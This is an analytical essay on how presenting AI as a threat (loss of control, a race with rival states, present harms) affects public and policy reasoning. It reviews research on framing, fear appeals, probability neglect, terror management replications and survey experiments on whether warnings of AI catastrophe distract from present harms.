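# How presenting AI as a threat affects public and policy reasoning

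## What it means to frame AI as a threat, and how to judge the reasoning that follows

Most people know artificial intelligence (AI) partly through warnings about it. Some computer scientists warn that advanced systems could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Governments warn that a rival country will get ahead. Prosecutors, researchers and campaigners point to harm AI already does, such as chatbots that draw children into sexual conversations or software that reproduces racial bias. The people who give these warnings usually describe the danger partly to prompt action. Well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people disagreed about how these descriptions affect the thinking of the public and policymakers, and the safety rules that result.

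### Framing

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects stand out, which can change how people judge it. Scholars have used the word loosely. The political scientist Druckman (2001) complained that "frame" and "framing" "typically evade precise and consistent definition".

Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, told some Americans that 80% of the country lives close enough to a hospital to get adequate care in an emergency, and told others that 20% lives too far away. Researchers call this equivalence framing, because both wordings state the same fact. In emphasis framing, speakers stress different facts. For example, a campaigner for rural hospitals might talk about patients who died on the road, while a budget official talks about the cost of keeping a half-empty ward open, and both may be telling the truth. About nine in ten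 frames tested in political experiments are emphasis frames, according to *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025).

Almost everything said about AI as a threat is emphasis framing, which presents different facts rather than the same fact in different words. This affects how much blame an audience deserves for being swayed. Two groups that learn different facts may be right to judge an issue differently. If they learn the same fact and judge it differently, something other than the fact has moved them, though a listener can reasonably take the choice of wording as a hint. Sports commentators, for example, tend to quote a good team's wins and a bad team's losses. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Psychology of Framing* that nobody can communicate without framing, and that its effects reflect "a sensible response to messages that communicate different information".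 They add that looking at an issue through several frames can improve reasoning.

Frames also fail fairly often to change people's views. *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* tested identical policy proposals in six European countries with two introductions, one about climate change and one about energy security. Average support did not differ significantly. Shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a frightening introduction must have had an effect.

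### Three ways to present AI as a threat

A threat frame describes AI primarily as a possible source of harm that people need protection from. Three such frames recur in arguments about AI policy, each focused on a different danger.

In the loss-of-control frame, the danger is advanced AI itself. The best-known expression of this frame is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to "open up discussion" and make it common knowledge that many experts shared the concern.

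The sentence contains no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no remedy. It also compares priorities rather than risks, which makes it a weaker claim. A government might sensibly give two dangers equal priority even though one is much less likely, because it has done so little about that one. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", compared the risks themselves, which the statement's signatories had not done.

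Others who used the same frame did propose a remedy. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, had asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It wanted the halt to last at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

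The rival-state frame treats another country's lead in AI as the danger. In a December 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump wrote that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". He argued that to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", so the order directs the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not name the adversaries, but the Associated Press' *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025) identified the competitors as Chinese and quoted Trump telling reporters that "there's only going to be one winner".

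The present-harm frame concerns harm that is already occurring or close at hand. The 2023 letter calling for a halt cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the AI ethics research institute DAIR, objected to the letter and said that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present". It attributed these harms to what people and corporations do with automated systems, and called for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

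State attorneys general also use the present-harm frame. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about chatbots that had engaged in sexual roleplay with children. Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti, who led the group, said in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) that AI can present threats to children that are "more immediate, more personal, and more dangerous than any prior technology". The group demanded guardrails in company policies and promised legal consequences for firms that knowingly do harm.

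Different fears therefore call for different remedies. A six-month halt in training is a precaution to someone who fears losing control of AI, but close to surrender to someone who fears losing an AI race. Liability for harm to children would do little to address either fear. A finding about one threat frame may not apply to the others, and the question "does fear of AI lead to more regulation?" has no single answer because it depends on which fear is meant.

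In practice people mix the frames. The attorneys general wished the companies "success in the race for AI dominance" in the same letter that threatened them. In his order against state regulation, Trump asks his advisers to draft a federal override of state laws but exempts child-safety laws from it. Some research on public discussion of AI divides the frames differently. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier study of news coverage that found four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and effective accelerationism (a movement that favors building AI as fast as possible). Fear of a rival state is not a separate category there, although it is now the stated reason for much American policy.

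### How to judge a person's reasoning

Reasoning quality is a matter of how someone gets to a view about AI, whichever view it is. Four tests cover most of it.

1. Belief moves with evidence. Good news about safety lowers a person's estimate of the danger, and bad news raises it.
2. Support for a policy depends on whether the policy would work.
3. Costs, other risks and the people whom a measure affects stay in view. (Which beings a person counts as mattering at all, the "moral circle", is part of this.)
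4. The person resists falsehoods, including false claims that happen to fit the fear.

The first test is especially hard to meet when emotions are strong. When a risk arouses intense feeling, people focus on the bad outcome and hardly consider how unlikely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "probability neglect". *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) drew on experiments about electric shocks and arsenic, and on public reactions to hazardous waste dumps and anthrax. As a rough measure of the effect, Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that people may value removing a dreaded risk almost equally in two situations even when the probabilities differ by a factor of 20 or more. Applied to AI, this would describe a person who reacts the same way to a 10% chance of catastrophe as to a 0.5% chance, even if they have estimated the danger accurately.

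Many studies take the simpler measure of whether people become more worried. A rise in worry does not by itself show that people understand AI better or that they are panicking. Sahn and colleagues ran their hospital experiment alongside three others, on school dropouts, drinking water and debris in fish, in a survey of 3,510 American adults. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read the negative wording were 0.67 points angrier and 0.47 points more worried than people who read the positive wording, and they rated the problem 0.48 points more serious. Both wordings gave the same underlying fact, so the more worried group had not learned anything more about hospitals or fish.

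In another part of the experiment, the researchers described invented government programs, in the hospital case one costing $10 billion a year, either as raising the share of good outcomes from 80% to 90% or as cutting the share of bad ones from 20% to 10%. Support was practically the same under both descriptions, even though the wording had changed how concerned people were. This is mildly reassuring about the public, but it doesn't show that people pass the second test, because the program worked equally well in both versions. An experiment would have to offer frightened people both a good remedy and a bad one to find out whether they can tell the difference.

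Support for regulation is no better as a measure of how well people reason. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about AI policy, includes typical questions, such as whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society and how far the respondent agrees that it "requires regulation", each on a seven-point scale. These questions are reasonable measures of opinion, but a respondent can choose 7 after careful thought or after watching a film. The question about regulation also doesn't specify which regulation, what its drawbacks would be, or which harm it would address. The rival-state frame shows the difficulty clearly, because people persuaded by it may become more alarmed about AI and less willing to regulate it.

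### How an accurate frame can mislead

Framing can mislead people without anyone lying. If the figures are right, it is accurate to say either that 20% of Americans live too far from a hospital or that 80% do not. The attorneys general cited cases in which chatbots had allegedly encouraged teenagers toward suicide. Even if every case happened exactly as they described, the list doesn't show how common such cases are, or how many teenagers a blanket ban would cut off from something useful. A reader who answers those questions out of fear is reasoning badly from accurate information. Reassuring frames can mislead in the same way. A company can accurately list the diseases its models may help to cure and still leave its audience too calm.

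Wording can affect what people accept as true. Sahn and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Benjamin Hilbig in which people were much more willing to believe that police had left 30% of rape cases unsolved than that police had solved 70% of them. If bad news seems more credible just because it is bad, a threat frame might make both true and false warnings easier to believe. The fourth test therefore needs separate evidence, because a study that only measures belief in accurate warnings would miss any effect on belief in false ones.

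### How to judge a policy

A law or an executive order needs different tests from a person's beliefs. It should state the hazard it addresses clearly enough that a reader can learn what could go wrong, and for whom. Its burdens should fit the size and likelihood of that hazard. People should be able to check whether it works and revise it if it does not, and it should last beyond the alarm that produced it.

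Few measures do well on all of these. President Biden's 2023 order on AI stated that safety requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. That is a good start on checking, but the order did not last. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and later called it an attempt "to paralyze this industry". His own order of June 2026 addresses a fairly definite hazard, attacks on computer systems and critical infrastructure. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it calls for a classified process to measure how capable AI models are at such attacks and for a voluntary arrangement with developers, and it rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing. Officials may be able to check whether that works, but outsiders will find it harder because the measurements are secret.

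A policy can often be open to revision and still last. A rule with a fixed review date can survive for decades while its details change, whereas a rule that officials cannot adjust tends to invite repeal. Taken alone, durability is also the least important of the tests, because a bad law does more harm the longer it lasts.

### Two hypotheses about alarm

People who study or practice this kind of warning disagree about its effects, and both camps have a serious case.

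According to the mobilizing hypothesis, alarm brings a real danger the attention and action it deserves. The hypothesis assumes that neglect is a common failure, perhaps the usual one for disasters that have not happened yet. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, observes that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases that really did go wrong. Social obstacles matter too. If experts keep quiet because each fears looking foolish, a public statement can free them all to speak, which is how the Center for AI Safety justified its one-sentence statement. The attorneys general conceded that government watchdogs had moved too slowly on social media's harm to children, and gave this as a reason to move early on AI.

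According to the narrowing hypothesis, alarm makes people focus only on the feared outcome and so favors hasty or misdirected measures. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that frightened people exaggerate the benefits of precautions and so overreact harmfully, both in private life and in politics. Securitization theory, a body of work in international relations, adds a political version in which accepting something as a threat to survival legitimizes exceptional measures. For a version specific to AI, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars felt that stories about AI alternate between presenting it as a threat and as a miracle cure, and that this misleads the public. The interviews are evidence of what scholars believed about the public, not evidence about the public itself. A later, sharper claim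 is that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from the harm AI does now, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call the distraction hypothesis. Critics who make this claim often add that the diversion benefits technology companies.

Sunstein's work appears on both sides of the dispute without inconsistency. He describes how a vivid outcome draws people's attention away from its probability, which can correct neglect if they were paying the danger too little attention but leads them to overreact if they were already paying enough. An experiment showing only that threatening messages make people think less about probability would therefore not settle the dispute. That would also require knowing how worried people were to begin with and how large the danger is, and experts disagree about the size of the danger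 from advanced AI.

The two hypotheses predict different results that researchers can observe. If alarm mobilizes people, those who hear a warning should come to favor measures that address the danger over measures that do not, while keeping their other concerns. The resulting rules should stay in force after news coverage declines. If alarm narrows people's thinking, they should favor almost any measure that sounds protective, lose interest in competing risks and believe more falsehoods. Officials should then write rules quickly against a vaguely described enemy and find them hard to withdraw.

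## What psychology experiments show about threat and thinking

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have given people frightening messages, mostly about tooth decay, smoking, disease and dangerous driving, and recorded what they did next. Few of these experiments concern public policy, but they have an advantage over opinion surveys. Researchers decide at random who gets the frightening message, so any sizeable difference between the groups is probably due to the message.

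### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a danger, usually with advice on how to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples, with a total of 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a more frightening message than the comparison group, and researchers compared the groups' attitudes, intentions or behavior.

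The average effect was modest, at d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), and the effect varied a great deal across samples. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. A d of 0.29 means that about 61% of the people who got the frightening message ended up closer to its advice than the average person in the comparison group. If the message had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

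Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions under which scaring people backfires, as many practitioners believe it does, and found none. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents still argue that frightening messages set off defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Extra fear doesn't seem to help much. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), though the interval (−0.34 to 0.24) is wide enough that there could be a real difference in either direction.

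Threatening messages raise people's fear much more than they change what people do. In the 71 samples that measured how afraid people said they felt, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) also found a large effect on fear, a correlation of 0.64. Yet in the 27 driving samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed, the effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior was only 0.11, and the confidence interval included zero. Vaccination research shows a similar pattern. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got the vaccine, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference.

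### Threat and efficacy

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, which explains reactions to a fear appeal by combining perceived threat with efficacy. Efficacy is the belief that a recommended response would work and that one can carry it out.

| | High efficacy | Low efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| High threat | Danger control: the person acts on the danger | Fear control: the person avoids the subject, plays it down or rejects the message |
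| Low threat | Little response: the remedy seems sound but unnecessary | No response: the person ignores the message |

Suppose a student reads that a common virus causes cancer. If she thinks the vaccine works and the campus clinic offers it free, she can deal with the danger by making an appointment. If she thinks the vaccine is useless, or can't get it, she is frightened and sees no way to protect herself. The easiest way to feel better is to decide that the warning is exaggerated. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes these two reactions as managing the threat and managing one's emotional reaction to it. A student who thinks the virus is harmless has no reason to consider the vaccine.

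The evidence supports about half of this. In the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they did not. The two kinds of message may also differ in other ways, so experiments that varied efficacy directly are more convincing. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, the threat had no effect on people's intentions when the message was low in efficacy (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81), with more than 270 people in each comparison. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, the effects were 0.36, 0.52 and 1.71 at low, medium and high efficacy.

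The prediction of denial has less support. If frightened people without a remedy retreat into fear control, messages without an efficacy statement should fail or backfire, but on average they still worked. This isn't quite a fair test of the model, because leaving out a remedy is different from convincing people that none exists. Smokers, for example, know how to stop smoking without being told. Someone who hears that AI may cause human extinction has no such background knowledge, and may be more like the student who can't get the vaccine.

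Fear-appeal studies have a bigger limitation as evidence about how well people reason. Researchers count a fear appeal as effective when people move toward its advice, and the advice is nearly always good, such as flossing, driving sober or getting a tetanus shot. A message that frightened people into adopting a useless remedy would count as equally effective.

A few of the experiments offer evidence on whether frightened people can tell a good remedy from a bad one, because they paired the threat with either strong or weak arguments. The results conflict. In one study by Meijnders and colleagues, the threat made people more favorable when the arguments were strong (0.47) and less favorable when they were weak (−0.27), as careful reasoning would. In another study by the same group, the effect was nearly the same for strong and weak arguments (0.47 and 0.46). De Hoog and colleagues found a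 similar pattern (0.65 and 0.51), which suggests that fear made people readier to accept almost any case for protection. These studies are the closest that fear-appeal research comes to testing the mobilizing hypothesis against the narrowing one, but each comparison involved between 32 and 54 people, far too few to settle the matter.

### Anxiety and the search for information

Affective intelligence theory, which the political scientist George Marcus and colleagues developed, is more hopeful about the effects of alarm. It holds that people normally rely on habit in politics, voting for their usual party and trusting their usual sources. When something unfamiliar makes them anxious, they set habit aside, pay attention and look for information. On this theory, anxiety makes people better citizens, at least for a while.

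In *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information*, Albertson and Gadarian (2015) agree that anxious people look for information, but argue that they are drawn to threatening news in particular. In the experiment behind their journal article of the same name, they made some people anxious about immigration and then gave them a website to search. In *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, they draw on their studies of immigration, public health, terrorism and climate change to conclude that anxiety triggers learning but gives priority to threatening information. They add that anxious people may put more trust in government during a crisis, which can leave them open to manipulation.

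It can be reasonable to prefer threatening news. Someone who finds a strange mole on their arm is right to read about skin cancer before reading about freckles. But if they then forget how they chose their reading, they can respond sensibly to every article and still overestimate the danger. They might open nine alarming articles and one reassuring one, then treat the ten as a fair sample. This is an awkward case for the tests of reasoning quality, because the person's beliefs do respond to evidence, but the evidence they see is lopsided.

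Marcus and his critics therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both expect an alarmed public to learn more. Whether what people learn is accurate depends on what is available to read, and on whether good news about safety is as easy to find as bad news.

### Fear and anger

A national experiment after the September 11 attacks shows why researchers should not group unpleasant emotions together as "concern", as they often do. In November 2001, Lerner and colleagues questioned a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 through devices that connected their televisions to the internet. They prompted some participants to feel fear about the attacks and others to feel anger, then asked how likely various dangers were over the next year.

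Lerner and colleagues found in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* that fear made people estimate risks as higher and plan more precautions, while anger had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared among people who were already fearful or angry. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. A year later, the team induced the two emotions again in part of the sample and got the same result.

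The researchers had predicted this from appraisal-tendency theory, which holds that each emotion comes with a way of sizing up a situation, and that this carries over into later judgments. Fearful people feel that events are uncertain and out of their hands, while angry people feel sure about what happened and who did it, and able to do something about it. In a companion experiment reported in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that people they had made angry gave more causes for the attacks than people they had made sad.

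Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, found that the same respondents' judgments of terror risks also varied with whether they lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, while their judgments of routine risks such as violent crime did not. So people did distinguish between dangers. But beliefs should change in response to evidence, and a brief prompt to feel a particular emotion changed their estimates without telling them anything about terrorism.

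The angry participants may have judged the risk more accurately than the fearful ones. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), the average respondent put the chance of being directly affected by terrorism within a year at 20%. Lerner called this an overwhelming overestimate, so lower estimates were probably more accurate. Yet angry people supported tougher policies than fearful people did, even though they thought further attacks less likely, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). Someone who predicted policy views only from how dangerous people believed terrorism to be would have wrongly expected the fearful group to support the tougher policies.

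This matters for AI because the threat frames differ in whether they include someone to blame. The rival-state frame has a foreign adversary, and the present-harm frame often has a company. In the loss-of-control frame, the culprits are sometimes reckless laboratories, but the main danger is a machine that doesn't exist yet. This is a guess, but if the findings on terrorism carry over to AI, frames with a culprit should make people angrier and so more inclined to favor confrontation over precaution.

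### Probability neglect

Cass Sunstein's claim that people pay less attention to probability when they feel strongly rests partly on an experiment that Rottenstreich and Hsee report in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid some chance of a short, painful electric shock, or some chance of losing $20. The median answers were as follows.

| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
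|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount people would pay to avoid losing money rises 18-fold as the risk goes from remote to nearly certain, while the amount they would pay to avoid a shock rises by less than half. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, someone who weighed the outcome strictly by its probability would pay about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of it, but people offered $7, about 70 times as much.

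People also overpaid to avoid the small risk of losing money, by a factor of about five by the same calculation. This fits prospect theory, the standard account of how people treat gambles, in which they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Rottenstreich and Hsee add that the distortion grows when the outcome arouses strong feeling. The body may respond similarly. In a 1975 experiment by Elliott, people's heart rates while waiting for a shock did not depend on whether its probability was 50% or 100%.

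A person may reasonably pay the $7, because waiting for a possible shock is unpleasant whatever the odds. That reasoning applies only to what people buy for their own comfort. When a government spends money on a frightening but very unlikely danger, it relieves people's dread, but it may give up a larger reduction in a less frightening risk.

This experiment suggests that neglecting probability can make people panic over a small danger and stay strangely calm about a large one. People usually cite it as evidence that alarm leads to overreaction, but if $7 is too much to pay to avoid a 1% chance of harm, $10 looks rather low for a 99% chance.

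In the experiment, the researchers told participants the odds, but nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. Two people who react equally strongly to very different published estimates of that risk may be neglecting probability, or they may distrust the estimates.

### Officials under threat

The evidence so far concerns individuals, mostly members of the public. Officials respond to threats as members of organizations, with colleagues, procedures and budgets. The best-known theory of how organizations respond is threat-rigidity, which the management scholars Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed in 1981. They argued that when an organization is threatened, its managers consult fewer sources and interpret what they hear in familiar terms, while decisions move to a small group at the top. They thought both changes push the organization toward the response it has practiced most.

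Falling back on a familiar response to a threat can be the right thing to do. Hospital staff, for example, should follow the drill in a familiar emergency. Rigidity does harm when the threat is new and the old drill doesn't fit it. Officials who learn that AI is a danger may likewise use whatever tools their agency already has, such as export controls at a trade ministry or secrecy at an intelligence service.

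Staw and colleagues built the theory from earlier research on individuals, groups and organizations, and did not test it on policymakers. A 2005 study by Clark Gilbert of how newspaper companies responded to digital media suggests that the theory holds for routines but not for spending. Managers who saw the internet as a threat funded online ventures that they might otherwise have underfunded, but ran them much like the printed paper. If governments behave in the same way, presenting AI as a threat would be more likely to produce new institutes and funding than new ways of working.

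Tannenbaum and colleagues cite research that suggests a rival prediction. In that research, people who were thinking about losses became more willing than usual to take risks. By that logic, officials who believe their country is about to lose an AI race might take bigger risks instead of holding to their existing approach. Findings about newspapers may not apply to government ministries, and it would be unwise to predict officials' behavior from any of this work without looking at what they have done.

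### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their worldview more strongly and judge its critics more harshly. A warning about human extinction is a reminder of death, so if the theory is right, such warnings might make people more nationalistic at a time when cooperation between rival countries could be important for safety.

In the best-known experiments, American participants imagine their own death, while a control group imagines something dull such as watching television. Both groups then rate two essay writers, one who praises the United States and one who criticizes it. In 1994 Greenberg and colleagues found that thinking about death strengthened the preference for the patriotic writer, and hundreds of studies on related effects followed.

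*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat this experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure the replication team worked out with the original researchers, and the others designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. The combined estimate in the final paper was g = 0.07 (g is nearly the same statistic as d), with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

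Three critics, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, replied that the team had broken its own plan. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each condition, and when they dropped the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect. To see how much such choices mattered, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, analyzed the data under 45 rules for whom to include. All but two of the analyses favored no effect. Those two favored an effect by only 1.5 and 1.7 to 1, and each used less than half of the data. With almost everyone included, the evidence favored no effect by about 10 to 1. Under the critics' selections, the evidence was too weak to support either side, because the strictest selection kept only about a tenth of the participants.

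A better objection is that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election as president, when Americans' patriotism may have been unusual. At least one of the original authors said that they would not have run the study then. But AI warnings also reach people during elections, and an effect that disappears in a tense political season isn't much use for predicting how people will respond to those warnings.

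Later replications have not supported the theory. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports failures with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. Preregistered studies in *Defending one's worldviews under mortality salience*, the largest with 1,356 people, gave a combined estimate of 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, did confirm with 3,447 people in 11 countries that researchers can make people think about death, but the effect was stronger immediately than after a delay. The theory's supporters had argued that people defend their worldview only after a delay because they suppress thoughts of death at first and the thoughts return later. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that the stronger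 immediate effect contradicts this explanation.

The older literature is impressive mainly for its size. In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, and concluded that some real effects probably exist but many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18 (a d of about 0.37). The average study had about 28 people per group, enough to detect such an effect only about a quarter of the time. When hundreds of studies this small nearly all report success, many failures have probably gone unpublished.

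Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic's reanalysis of the same data, reached a harsher conclusion. After correcting for selective publication, it could not rule out that all of the significant results were false positives, although 15 studies had results too strong to be explained by chance. The evidence is somewhat better for experiments that combined a reminder of death with a reminder of a social norm. *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, by Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.34 in these experiments, but it also found signs of publication bias.

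This evidence does not justify assuming that talk of extinction makes people more nationalistic, and fear-appeal research doesn't support the idea either. In the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, 89 of the samples received messages that used the word "death", and the analysis confirmed none of the three predictions it drew from terror management theory.

### Dangers that are abstract, disputed and collective

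In a typical fear appeal, the danger is familiar, it threatens the person's own body, experts agree on it, and the person can take the recommended action alone. Warnings about AI differ from this in nearly all of these respects.

The effect of a fear appeal may depend on who is in danger. In a small experiment by Powell in 1965, a threat to the listener's family had a large positive effect (0.84), a threat to the listener had a negative one (−0.52), and a threat to the nation had almost none (0.01). Each comparison involved fewer than 30 people, so this is very weak evidence. The analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues provides somewhat better evidence, from 13 samples on environmental or social topics. Their average effect was 0.24, not far below the overall average, but the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45. Fear appeals probably work for collective dangers, but how well is uncertain.

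Efficacy applies less easily to AI than to smoking. A smoker can quit, but ordinary citizens cannot make an AI model safe and can at most support a policy. They then have to believe that the policy would work, that the government would carry it out, and that other countries would not undo it. A warning about AI can fail if people doubt any of these, even if they fully accept the danger.

Abstract dangers also tend to be severe without feeling personal. Researchers distinguish severity, how bad the outcome would be, from susceptibility, how likely it is to happen to you. Messages that stressed both had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for messages that stressed only severity. The severity-only messages changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behavior. The *Statement on AI Risk* stresses only severity. If the findings transfer, it should change what people say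 about AI more than what they do about it. Campaigns about harm to children can more easily make the danger feel personal, since most parents can picture their own child using a chatbot.

When experts disagree about a danger, people's response to a warning depends a great deal on who gives it. In a 1975 experiment by Fukada, a low-efficacy threat message had an effect of −0.19 from a source with little credibility and 0.58 from a credible one. For high-efficacy messages, the effects were 0.31 and 0.89. Credibility made at least as much difference as efficacy did. Other experiments found smaller differences, and one found the reverse. Most fear-appeal research has not tested source credibility because it uses warnings from health authorities that people already trust. Warnings about AI, by contrast, come from scientists who contradict one another and from companies that sell AI.

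When a danger is disputed, researchers also have no agreed level of risk to compare people's estimates with. They could call Americans' estimates of terrorism too high because they had some idea of the true risk, but they can't judge anyone's estimate of AI catastrophe that way. They can still check whether the estimate changes in response to evidence.

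## Experiments that show people threatening messages about AI

In the past few years, researchers have run similar experiments with messages about AI. Typically, people recruited online read a few headlines or a short article, then answer questions about how dangerous AI is and what governments should do. These studies test responses to AI directly, so readers don't have to guess whether findings about other threats, such as tooth decay, also apply to it. But nearly all of them measure changes in opinion, and few can show whether the people who changed their minds were reasoning well.

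### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from the harm AI does now. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

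In each study, one group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis testing.

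| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
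| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the ratings of present harms fell, although they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In Study 2, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In the larger Study 3, the same rating rose slightly. The 95% confidence interval for that rise, calculated from the reported p-value, is roughly −0.18 to 0.40, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely. The simple average of the two studies is a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale.

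In Study 3, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

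The caution is sensible, because people can rate every risk as worrying even though attention and money are limited. Someone can give biased software 8 out of 10 before and after reading about extinction, and still stop reading about biased software. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and to rate the importance of other social issues, which comes closer to what the critics fear, but their article reports no results for these questions. Many critics also worry more about legislators being distracted than citizens, and an experiment on the public can't show whether legislators are.

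When people in Study 3 were asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, they rated catastrophe about the same as present harms. Hoes and Gilardi see this as a sign of a balanced view, but the result is puzzling, because anyone who took the question literally should have rated a catastrophe for humanity well above job losses or misinformation. Perhaps people rated catastrophe lower because they thought it improbable, even though they were asked to suppose that it happened. If so, the impact ratings are a poor measure of what people think about impact, and the drop in Study 2 means even less than it seems to.

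The researchers also listed conspiracies and belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI among their 19 outcomes. Both are directly relevant to whether alarm makes people more gullible, but the published article focuses on distraction and reports no results for either.

### Alarm that spreads

In Study 1, the catastrophe headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. A commentary on the research summarizes this pattern in its title, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The result is evidence against the distraction hypothesis, but it doesn't clearly show that people reasoned well. A headline about AI escaping human control contains very little information about whether hiring software is biased. Readers may have inferred that AI is more powerful than they had thought, and so more able to do harm of every kind, which would be reasonable. Or they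 may have just felt worse about AI, and that feeling affected every answer they gave.

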